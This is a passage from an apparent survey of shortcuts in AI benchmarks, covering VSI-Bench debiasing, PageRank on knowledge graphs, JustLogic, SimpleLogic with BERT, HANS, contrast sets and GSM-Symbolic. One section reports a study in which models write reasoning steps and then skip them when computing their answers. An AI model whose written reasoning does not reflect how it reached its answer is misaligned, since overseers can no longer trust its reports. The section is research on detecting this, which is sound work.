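Brown and colleagues made the released VSI-Bench-Debiased with filters they wrote by hand for each question type, not with this algorithm. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The table shows LLaVA-Video-7B's scores before and after training on the 10,000 similar questions.

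| Questions | Training | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | Before | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| All 5,130 | After | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| The 2,362 kept | Before | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| The 2,362 kept | After | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Filtering lowers the trained model's blind score by 12.7 points and its score with video by 8.4, so the gap between them widens from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting 54% of the questions at random leaves the gap at 12.4 on average, so the filters did remove questions for which the video mattered less. However, among the seven models Brown and colleagues tested, the gap widened substantially only for the two with the highest blind scores on the original benchmark.

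Automatic pruning worked less well than the hand-written filters. It widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 when it deleted the same number of questions, balanced across question types. A version that did not balance the types deleted 19.5% of the questions and left the gap unchanged. On MMMU, where there was little to remove according to the stress test, deleting 100 questions increased another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, which is well within the range of results from 1,000 random deletions.

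Which questions are removed also depends heavily on the predictor. In one comparison, Qwen2-7B selected 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the random forest selected 1,000, but only 68 questions were on both lists. Two random lists of these lengths would share about 39. Part of the difference may be due to ranking, since the language model's list ranked questions by how much training helped, while the forest's ranked them by the bias score itself.

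The shorter benchmark is less precise and has a different mix of questions. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. That left 54 medium-difficulty questions, so the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 13 points. *ReTAC* gives equal weight to the easy, medium and hard groups of direction questions, and then to each of eight tasks, so these 54 questions make up about 4% of its overall score.

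The filters also leave a higher share of unusually sized objects, because they remove questions in which an object is close to its typical size. A person who judges size partly by knowing how big such objects usually are would also do worse on the remaining questions, even with the video. Brown and colleagues caution that deleting questions can create new patterns in the answers, and they did not rerun the stress test on the shorter version. They released that version as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench.

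Developers now cite scores on the debiased version of VSI-Bench as evidence of real spatial understanding. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) presents two models that score 62.7 and 63.3 on VSI-Bench and 56.4 and 57.0 on the debiased version, and treats the small drop of 6.3 points as a sign that they do not depend on shortcuts. But the seven models that Brown and colleagues tested with video lost between 2.1 and 8.4 points, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had one of the lowest blind (no-video) scores, also lost 6.3. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence of whether a model uses shortcuts. A blind score on the debiased version would be more informative, since the trained LLaVA-Video-7B still scores 32.0 on it without the video.

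### Ranking by closeness in a knowledge graph

In knowledge graph completion, a model has to fill in the missing part of a fact, such as the country in "Paris, capital of, ?". It ranks all the entities in the graph, and the usual score is the percentage of questions for which the correct entity is in the top ten. In the inductive form of the task, the model trains on one graph and answers questions about another with different entities, so it can't rely on what it has learned about particular entities.

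Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, tried answering these questions with personalized PageRank, a formula that measures how close each node is to a starting node. It imagines a walker who follows edges at random and, at each step, may jump back to the start with probability α. The score of node v for starting node s is:

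score(v) = α Σ (1 − α)ᵏ Pₖ(s→v), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Pₖ(s→v) is the probability that k random steps from s end at v. Shorter walks get more weight. With α = 0.15, the factor (1 − α)ᵏ is 0.72 for two steps and 0.44 for five.

The formula has no learned parameters and ignores edge labels, so it would rank the candidates for "Paris, capital of, ?" and "Paris, twin city of, ?" the same way. Even the Graph Soft Counter gives each type of edge its own weight. The table compares PageRank with the best trained system on each dataset and with a still simpler method that ranks entities by their number of edges.

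| Dataset | Type | Best trained system | PageRank | Number of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN v1 | Inductive | 82.6 | 77.1 | 10.4 |
| FB v1 | Inductive | 60.7 | 41.2 | 20.5 |
| FB v4 | Inductive | 66.8 | 38.4 | 16.1 |
| WN18RR | Ordinary | 59.9 | 46.2 | 2.0 |
| FB15k-237 | Ordinary | 66.6 | 2.7 | 6.0 |

Across the inductive datasets, the best trained system scored roughly 25% to 30% higher than PageRank on average. On one of them, ILPC-L, PageRank scored higher, with 22.5 to the trained system's 14.6.

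The cause is how researchers made the inductive datasets. They took a few random entities from an ordinary dataset, such as FB15k-237, and collected their neighbours up to two edges away, which removed many edges. A right answer usually has several short connections to the entity in the question, so it stays close even when some disappear. Wrong answers have fewer connections and end up much further away. Across 25 datasets, the difference in average distance between right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.87 with PageRank's score.

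Shomer and colleagues built new datasets by dividing each graph into parts that already had few edges between them. PageRank's average score fell from 21.4 to 10.8 on the datasets made from FB15k-237, and from 66.0 to 45.1 on those made from WN18RR. However, it still scored 66.2 on one of the two new WN18RR test graphs, where the best trained system, NBFNet, scored 75.5.

They interpret lower scores on the new datasets as the effect of removing the shortcut. The results for NBFNet, a graph neural network, are mixed. Its average on the WN18RR datasets fell from 72.2 to 52.5, in line with PageRank. On the FB15k-237 datasets, it rose from 24.8 to 26.9 while PageRank's score halved. NBFNet may have relied on distance in the WN18RR datasets, but there is little sign that it did in the FB15k-237 datasets. Closeness is a reasonable clue in any graph of facts. It becomes a problem here because cutting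 up the graph made it a much stronger clue than it was in the original data.

### Matching words in a logic benchmark

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark meant to test deduction alone. A program generates a paragraph of premises and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement is true, false or uncertain given those premises. The program fills in the logical structure with randomly chosen sentences, so knowledge of the world is little help. For example, a paragraph might use premises about relics and barking dogs to establish that fertilizers contain phosphorus.

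The benchmark passed a partial-input test. Without the premises, GPT-4 got 33.7% right, where guessing gives 33.3%. Chen and colleagues then fitted simple predictors to the training questions or wrote rules by hand, and got these results on the 1,050 test questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word counts, premises and statement | 37.0% |
| Weighted word frequencies, premises and statement | 38.4% |
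| Weighted word frequencies, statement only | 63.2% |
| Rule based on the statement's wording | 66.4% |
| Word-overlap rule, visible text only | 71.8% |
| Word-overlap rule, with the program's own symbols | 79.6% |

The word-overlap rule answers "uncertain" if the statement's content does not appear in the premises. Otherwise it uses the statement's wording to choose between "true" and "false". This works because the program takes true statements from the paragraph's conclusion, false ones from its negation, and uncertain ones from elsewhere. The program also negates only 30% of conclusions, so a statement containing "not" is more often false. With the program's symbols, the rule beats seven of the ten language models that Chen and colleagues tested.

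Part of the rule is logically sound. If a plain statement never appears in a consistent set of premises, the premises can neither prove nor refute it, so "uncertain" is correct. The shortcut is the reverse inference, that a statement which does appear must be true or false. It works only because the benchmark has no uncertain statements built from material in the premises.

The statement's wording is a separate clue to the answer. The program wraps nearly all true and false statements in phrases such as "the claim that … holds true", but only 37.9% of the uncertain ones. A predictor can use this difference without reading any premises.

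To estimate how much the models benefit, Chen and colleagues scored them again on questions that the word-overlap rule gets wrong:

| | All questions | True and false only | Where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% |

They conclude that the shortcut inflates weaker models' scores substantially and GPT-5.5's very little. The comparison is less clear, though, because the rule rarely fails on uncertain statements, so the correct answer to more than four-fifths of the questions in the last column is "true" or "false". Those questions are harder for every model in the table. Many models also answer "uncertain" too often, perhaps when they fail to find a proof.

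Comparing the last two columns largely removes this effect. DeepSeek R1 scores another eight points lower where the rule is wrong, which suggests that it uses something like the rule, while Llama3-70B scores no lower. A model that followed the whole rule would get every question in the last column wrong, and none comes close. The models may still use the overlap to recognise uncertain statements, but this comparison hardly tests that. The figures for people come from only 126 answers, so people's higher score in the last column means little.

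### What a failed baseline rules out

In *PetriBench* (2026), Koussios, Jäger and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts and found almost none. Their benchmark uses Petri nets, diagrams of systems that change in steps. Places in the net hold tokens, and a transition can fire if the places that feed it hold enough of them. Firing removes those tokens and adds tokens elsewhere, along arrows called arcs. Some questions ask for a number, such as the fewest firings needed to collect a given number of tokens in one place. Others ask whether the net can get stuck, or whether its number of tokens can grow without limit.

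Koussios and colleagues fitted a linear model to each of six question types, using counts of places, transitions, arcs and tokens. They tested the models in five parts, as in the stress test. Accuracy ranged from 4.8 points below a trivial baseline to 4.0 points above it. Each yes-or-no type has 600 questions, so differences of about four points could easily be chance. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, got 77.8% on the hardest level, where guessing gives about 25%.

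This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds by adding up these particular counts, but it does not rule out other simple features. For example, the counts do not separate arcs that remove tokens from arcs that add them, and the balance between the two directly affects whether tokens can multiply. A linear model also cannot learn a rule in which two features matter only in combination, as when the ink colours of the timetable and question had to match. The result is weakest for questions with numerical answers. A prediction has to be exactly right after rounding, so a feature could predict the answer closely and still score almost nothing.

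The knowledge graph and logic benchmarks show that a simple baseline can fail even when a benchmark has shortcuts. On WN v1, counting an entity's edges scores 10.4, while PageRank scores 77.1 with no more knowledge of the facts, so the graph's shape reveals much more than the first score suggests. On JustLogic, a word-frequency model gets 38.4% right with the full text and 63.2% with the statement alone, although the full text includes the statement. The many irrelevant words in the premises probably obscure the useful ones. GPT-4 also failed without the premises, but it had no solved questions from which to learn the program's patterns, so the test could only detect knowledge-based shortcuts.

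Building a benchmark to defeat a particular baseline does not rule out shortcuts. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, whose makers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model that saw the whole question, then solved the benchmark easily.

A predictor's failure to find shortcuts in a benchmark is stronger evidence that the benchmark lacks them if the same predictor has found shortcuts elsewhere. Qwen2-7B's small gain on MMStar is reassuring partly because the same procedure produced a gain of 13.6 points on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. For PetriBench, researchers could plant a weak clue in newly generated nets, such as a few extra arcs whenever the answer is yes, and measure how strong the clue must be for the linear model to detect it.

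## Artificial logic problems in which the number of rules predicts the answer

The number of rules in a logic problem can help predict its answer, because more conclusions tend to follow when there are more rules. This shortcut comes from logic itself, unlike those in JustLogic, which came from the way a program worded its statements. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on such problems to find out whether it would learn to apply the rules. BERT relied partly on the number of rules. It was almost perfect on new problems from the same source but failed on many from a slightly different one.

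### Facts, rules and a query

The problems belong to a family called SimpleLogic. Each has some facts, some rules and a query. The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. Here is a tiny example:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is calm.
- Rules: If kind and calm, then patient. If patient, then happy. If rich, then famous.
- Query: Alice is happy.

A standard procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first round adds "patient" and the second adds "happy", so the answer is "true" and the problem has a depth of two. If the query were "Alice is famous", the answer would be "false", because nothing establishes that Alice is rich.

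SimpleLogic problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, with up to four rules per adjective and one to three conditions per rule, and their depth ranges from zero to six. A program picks the adjectives at random from a list of 150 and puts them into fixed sentence templates, so neither the meaning of the words nor the phrasing helps predict the answer.

### BERT can represent the correct procedure

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a BERT with n layers, some set of weights solves every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. The version they used has 12 layers, which is enough for ten steps, so if it failed on problems within that limit, it was not because the network was too simple.

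They proved this by writing the weights down. The first layer turns each rule into four slots, three for its conditions and one for its conclusion. Each slot holds a code that identifies an adjective and a number that is 1 if the adjective is proved and 0 if it is not. Rules with fewer than three conditions get fillers that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all fillers. Each later layer then carries out one round of forward chaining:

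1. Through attention, each condition finds the conclusions that have the same code and copies their number. The copy is slightly blurred, but it is at least 0.8 for a proved adjective and at most 0.2 for any other.
2. The layer adds up the three numbers in each rule. If the sum is s, it sets the rule's conclusion to 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If any condition fails, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the formula gives 0. The last layer also reads off the answer to the query. Zhang and colleagues built this network, and it solved every problem up to a depth of ten. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

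### Same problems, different sampling

To train BERT, Zhang and colleagues needed a varied sample of problems. Drawing uniformly from all possible problems doesn't work, because there are far more ways to write a large problem than a small one. More than 99.99% of the sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They therefore used two other methods:

- **Rule-priority** sampling first picks how many adjectives, facts and rules the problem will have. It then draws them at random, along with a query, and works out the answer.
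- **Label-priority** sampling first decides at random which adjectives will be true and which false. It then draws facts and rules that agree with this decision.

Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, split equally among the seven depths, and trained a separate BERT model on each set to answer "true" or "false" directly. The table shows accuracy in percent on new problems.

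| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

At depth 6, the model trained on rule-priority problems gets 95.5% right on problems of the same kind but 57.3% on label-priority problems, close to the 50% expected from guessing. BERT can learn to solve label-priority problems, since the model trained on them gets 99.0% right. Forward chaining works equally well on both kinds, so neither model can have learned it in full.

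Training on both kinds together did not solve the problem. The resulting model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted label-priority sampling so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, and the model's accuracy at depth 6 dropped to 55.2%.

They conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, which seems too sweeping for the rule-priority model. That model correctly answers more than 99% of problems with up to two steps under both methods, as it would if it followed the rules for short proofs and did something else for long ones. The label-priority model fails more clearly, because its accuracy on rule-priority problems has already fallen to 66.9% at a depth of one step.

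### Why more rules make "true" likelier

Adding the rule "If happy, then rich" to the example about Alice makes her rich and therefore famous, so the answer to "Alice is famous" changes from "false" to "true". No added rule can change an answer from "true" to "false", because everything already proved stays proved. If the adjectives and facts stay the same, adding rules at random can therefore only raise the chance that the answer is "true".

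The effect is large. Among rule-priority problems with 38 rules, 49.9% have the answer "true". Among those with 80 rules, 92.7% do.

The number of facts works the same way. Longer rules have the opposite effect, since a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues measured this with what they call the branching factor:

branching factor = (number of facts + total number of adjectives in the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

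The original example about Alice has two facts and three rules containing three, two and two adjectives, so its branching factor is (2 + 7) / (2 + 3) = 1.8. A higher branching factor makes the answer "true" less likely.

All three features predict the answer under both sampling methods and under uniform sampling, but the relationship differs between them. A model that has learned how the rule count predicts answers in one sample will misjudge problems from another, which would help explain the failures in the table. These features did not come from careless writers, unlike the word "nobody" that gives away answers in SNLI. A logic dataset will probably have such features unless its designers deliberately prevent it.

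### Taking away the rule count

To test whether BERT used the rule count, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rule-priority data. They balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the data, so that half of the problems with each number of rules were true and half were false. They kept the total size and the mix of rule counts the same. The table shows accuracy in percent at depth 6.

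| Trained on | Rule-priority test | Balanced test | Label-priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model drops by 7.2 points on the balanced test, and Zhang and colleagues write that only its use of the rule count can explain the drop. But the model trained on balanced data also does 2.6 points worse on the balanced test, so those problems may be a little harder. If so, the rule count would account for about 4.6 points of the drop. The original model clearly does more than count, since counting alone would get only about half of the balanced problems right.

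Retraining on balanced data raised accuracy on label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. Accuracy also rose by smaller amounts at depths 3, 4 and 5, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The rule count was therefore hindering the model from learning a more general method. But 68.1% is still far below the 99.0% that BERT can reach on these problems, so removing one feature fixed only part of the failure.

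### The cost of balancing

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all such features together would take too much computing. The cost follows from a short calculation. Take m problems that share some feature value, such as having 80 rules, and let p be the share with the commoner answer. To balance them by deletion, one keeps all (1 − p)m problems with the rarer answer and an equal number with the commoner one. That leaves 2(1 − p)m problems. To end up with m, one has to generate k times as many at the start, where

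k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, 92.7% were true. The formula gives 2 × 0.073 × 2,322 = 339 surviving problems, the number Zhang and colleagues report, and k is about 6.8. Because the mix of rule counts has to stay the same, the most lopsided group determines how much of the whole dataset must be discarded.

Combining features makes the groups more lopsided:

| Problems with | Share "true" (p) | k from the formula | k reported |
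|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| and 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

Rounding explains the small difference in the top row, since a share of 0.909 would give 5.5. These values are minimums, because other combinations may be more lopsided. To balance the rule count alone, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems as they kept, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Extending the balance from 80 rules to 110 would have required generating more than 100 times as many problems as they kept.

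The formula assumes that designers generate problems blindly and discard most of them, as in pruning a benchmark. A program could instead generate the rare cases directly, such as false problems with many rules. *RobustLR* (2022), a logic benchmark that includes negation, does this in part. It modifies label-priority sampling and uses negation to control how many statements are true and false in each problem, which avoids much of the waste. Its designers still had to discard problems to balance a third answer, "unknown", and controlling the answers does not remove every combination of features that might predict them.

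### Larger models and written steps

All of these results come from one 2022 experiment with BERT, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) reports that similar models also failed to transfer their skills between datasets. Training on SimpleLogic did not improve their performance on other logic datasets, and training on those datasets did not improve their performance on SimpleLogic, even though its logic is simpler. The paper takes this as evidence that the models had mostly learned statistical features. Differences in wording between the datasets could also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same templates throughout.

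Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, adapted SimpleLogic so that the answer was always "true" and gave a model credit only for a completely valid proof, so counting rules could not help. On problems that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo got 96.5% right when the rules appeared in the order of the proof, and between 76.0% and 84.5% when they appeared in other orders. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30.0% to 2.0% or less. Order makes no difference to the logic, so these drops show a weakness in the models, though not a reliance on the rule count. The models often invented a fact when the next rule on the list did not yet apply.

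*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,600 SimpleLogic-style problems up to 11 steps deep, and on another 3,600 with random strings of characters in place of the adjectives. OpenAI's GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 100% on both sets. The rule count almost never settles the answer by itself in these problems, so it cannot explain this score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with adjectives but only 65% with random strings. The adjectives carry no clue to the answer, and random strings may just be harder to read and copy accurately, so this drop isn't good evidence of a shortcut. A BERT model that Roy and colleagues trained on 40,000 problems scored 71% and 61% on the two sets.

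GPT-5's training data is not public, so we cannot tell why it succeeded. Experiments with small models offer some evidence that written steps help. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, used satisfiability problems, which ask whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. They trained models on written solutions that included guesses, deductions and backtracking. The models did well on problems from other distributions, where BERT had failed, but struggled when the number of variables differed from those seen in training.

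*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also reports success on problems longer than those used in training. In one experiment, a model was trained by reinforcement learning to follow chains of links in problems that needed at most four steps. It then solved every test problem, including some that needed 11 steps, by following the chain link by link.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports conflicting evidence. Its models learned to apply transformations in sequence and write out each step. The share of completely correct solutions fell from 100% on familiar sequences to 1% on new combinations and 0% on less familiar tasks. In some cases the written steps were right but the final answer was wrong, because the model had copied the closest pattern from training. The results may conflict because every link in a chain requires the same operation,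 so training on short chains covers everything a long one needs. A new combination of transformations may require something that wasn't covered in training.

### When models skip their own steps

A model can also write down a step and then ignore it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this with small models trained on calculations such as:

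2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. The middle expression is the written step. In some training examples, the researchers corrupted a number in the question or in the written step but kept the final answer correct. After training, they replaced the first number in the model's written step and checked whether its final answer changed. If it did, the model was calculating from the step, and if not, it was working directly from the question.

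Models used the written step as long as the share of corrupt training steps stayed below a threshold. Above it, they used the question instead. With errors in 1% of questions and 10% of steps, a model first learned to calculate from the step, which gave an accuracy of about 90%. With further training, it began to skip the step, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. When there were no errors, both routes were equally accurate, and the model used the step, probably because that takes one operation instead of two. When the questions were more complicated, models kept using the step at higher rates of step errors.

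Another experiment added a shortcut to calculations of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, modulo 38. The researchers treated c = 0, 2 or 19 as a shortcut because the answer is then often 0. They conclude that the models skipped the written step more when a shortcut was available. In one sentence they report the opposite result for the replacement test, but this appears to be a mistake, because their other measures agree with the conclusion.

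The evidence for this conclusion is weak, however, because on these problems the answer often should not change. When c is 0, the product is 0 whatever d is, so even a model that uses the step will give the same answer. When c is 19, the answer is 0 for every even d and 19 for every odd d, so half of all random replacements make no difference. When c is 2, one in 19 makes no difference. If the three values are equally common, a model that always used the step would keep its answer in about 52% of the shortcut problems, compared with about 8% of all problems. The measured gap could therefore appear even if the model never skipped the step. A fairer test would include only replacements that ought to change the answer. The experiment with corrupted steps doesn't have this flaw, since changing a number in a subtraction always changes the result.

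### Should any single feature predict the answer?

In SimpleLogic, the rule count is clearly a shortcut because the correct procedure is known and does not involve counting. Tasks in ordinary language often have no known correct procedure, and researchers disagree about which features a model may use. Zhang and colleagues think that a model that judges the sentiment of reviews should learn that "happy" goes with positive ones.

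Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single feature in a test of language understanding should carry information about the answer. With two possible labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. "Amazing" does appear more often in positive film reviews, but they attribute this to how people write reviews. A competent reader would look at the context, which might include a negation or sarcasm.

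They also modelled how biased writers produce such correlations. Suppose that half of all possible reviews with "amazing" are negative, but a writer rejects each negative one with probability r. The positive share then becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, two-thirds of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. Collecting more reviews from the same writers does not reduce this share, and only makes the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure it with a standard test:

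z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of a label among the n examples with the feature, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. SimpleLogic's 2,322 problems with 80 rules would have a z of about 41, while a value of 2 or 3 is usually enough to rule out chance.

On SNLI, the test flagged many words that earlier studies had missed, including common ones such as "for" and "near". Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained model single words as input. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the words most strongly tied to that label than for the words least tied to it. As they acknowledge, a single word is an unusual input, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

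In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing single words achieves too little. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive reviews, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the four pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs too would leave the model nothing to learn from, just as the ink-colour puzzle would have no solution if every combination of colours had "yes" and "no" equally often. They also argue that some correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader needs such default assumptions when a text leaves things out.

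Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that researchers should not judge a feature only by its correlation with the label. If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" will predict a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change whether the review is positive, whereas replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would. If writers used negation exactly half the time, neither "not" nor "delicious" would predict the label on its own, although changing either one would reverse the meaning. Since almost every word correlates with the label to some extent, Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the subject to identify the harmful correlations.

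*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes whether a label depends on a feature in a given context (necessity) from whether the feature is enough to produce the label (sufficiency). The word "not" can be necessary, because removing it may reverse a review's sentiment, but it is not sufficient, because adding it does not make every review negative. The paper concedes that all features might be spurious under a strict definition that requires a feature to be sufficient in every context.

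The rule count fails Eisenstein's test more clearly than most words do. Adding 40 rules about adjectives unrelated to the query raises the count but doesn't change the answer. An added rule can change the answer only if it helps complete a proof, and checking this requires the reasoning that a model skips by relying on the count.

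## New test questions on which the shortcut fails

Adding irrelevant rules to a logic problem can reveal that a model relies on the number of rules. Researchers can test for shortcuts in ordinary benchmarks in a similar way, by writing or selecting questions on which the shortcut and the intended reasoning give different answers, then comparing a model's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on the original ones. Lower accuracy on the new questions may mean that the model uses the shortcut, but it may also mean that the model memorised the original questions or that the new ones are harder.

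### Sentence pairs that trap word matching

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, an early test of this kind for models that judge whether a premise supports a hypothesis. They suspected that such models answer "supports" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. One item pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not support it.

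The rule usually works in MultiNLI, the models' training data, where 2,158 pairs fit the rule and only 261 contradict it. HANS has 30,000 pairs made from templates, and the rule gives the right answer for exactly half of them.

BERT and three older models did well on MultiNLI. On HANS, they were almost perfect where the rule works but mostly scored below 10% where it fails. A model that found the sentences confusing and guessed would score near 50%, so a model that gets nearly all of them wrong must be following something that points to the wrong answer. Every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so the test can't rule out that the models were reacting to something else the template sentences share. Pairs from similar templates with less overlap would have tested this.

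HANS is also harder than MultiNLI for people. Paid online workers got 76% of a sample right, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the rule worked (75%) or failed (77%), so they were evidently not using it.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order. So most of the models could handle such sentences but had not learned to from MultiNLI. Some of the improvement came from learning the templates. When the added pairs included no passive sentences that support the hypothesis, BERT got 0% of those sentences right.

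### Small edits that change the answer

Contrast sets, unlike HANS, can be built without guessing the shortcut in advance. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually so that the correct answer changed. In one item, Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. A model that relies only on features the edit leaves unchanged will give the same answer to both versions, so if the correct answer has changed, it will get at least one of them wrong.

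Across ten benchmarks, leading models scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited questions. For four of the benchmarks, the researchers also tested themselves, on edits that others in the team had written:

| Benchmark | Task | Model's drop | People's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is positive | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Judge whether a statement supports a claim | 4.6 | 1.2 |
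| Quoref | Work out whom or what a text refers to | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Gardner and colleagues conclude that people do about as well on the edited questions as on the originals. On Quoref, though, people's scores fell almost half as much as the model's, so the edited questions were probably harder. The model's score fell most on DROP, a reading benchmark that requires some arithmetic, and nobody measured human accuracy on its edited questions. Some of the DROP edits deliberately added reasoning steps. But the model scored higher on those questions (67.5) than on questions whose edits changed the order of events (47.3), so the added steps cannot fully explain the model's drop.

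On IMDb, BERT got both versions of a review right in 77.8% of pairs. Its scores on the two versions separately, 93.8% and 84.2%, imply that it got both wrong in almost no pairs. In about 22% of pairs, it therefore gave the same verdict on a review and on a version with the opposite meaning.

### What can cause a drop

Suppose that the writers of the quiz about photographs, where the answer to most "how many" questions is 2, add two new batches of these questions. In one batch the answer is always 2, and in the other it is always 3. A program that did well on the old quiz now does worse. The two batches help to show why:

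| Cause | Answer is 2 | Answer is 3 | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program memorised the old questions | Worse | Worse | It also fails on other new questions by the same writers |
| The program answers 2 by habit | No worse | Much worse | Its wrong answers are nearly all 2 |
| Counting three things is harder | No worse | Somewhat worse | People also do worse, and the program's wrong answers vary |

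The batch on which the shortcut still works is the most useful control, because researchers can use it to tell whether a model fails on new questions because it memorised the old ones or because the shortcut no longer works. HANS includes such a batch, but many later tests do not. Researchers can also train a model on the new kind of question to measure how difficult it is, as Zhang and colleagues did when they changed SimpleLogic's sampling method.

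### Grade-school problems with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. The resulting 5,000 variants need the same steps as the originals. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original questions was at the high end of the range of scores on the variants. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B scored almost as well on the variants as on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

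The researchers suggest that some original questions were in the models' training data. They also hypothesise that the models copy reasoning steps from training instead of reasoning logically. As further evidence, they cite the spread of scores across 50 sets of 100 variants each. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

The spread is weak evidence, because sets of 100 questions produce noisy scores. If a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, the standard deviation of its score on a set is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Its best score on 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points above its worst, or somewhat less if some questions are consistently easier than others. Any solver that makes occasional mistakes would show a spread like this, however it reasons. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous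 evaluations of language models* argues for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests in research of this kind.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) applied such tests to 20 of the models. Their method does not treat 50 variants of one question as 50 independent questions. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy when tested individually. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

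They also found that the variants tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match them. To measure the effect, they gave each question a numerical load:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n, summed over the whole numbers n written as digits in the question

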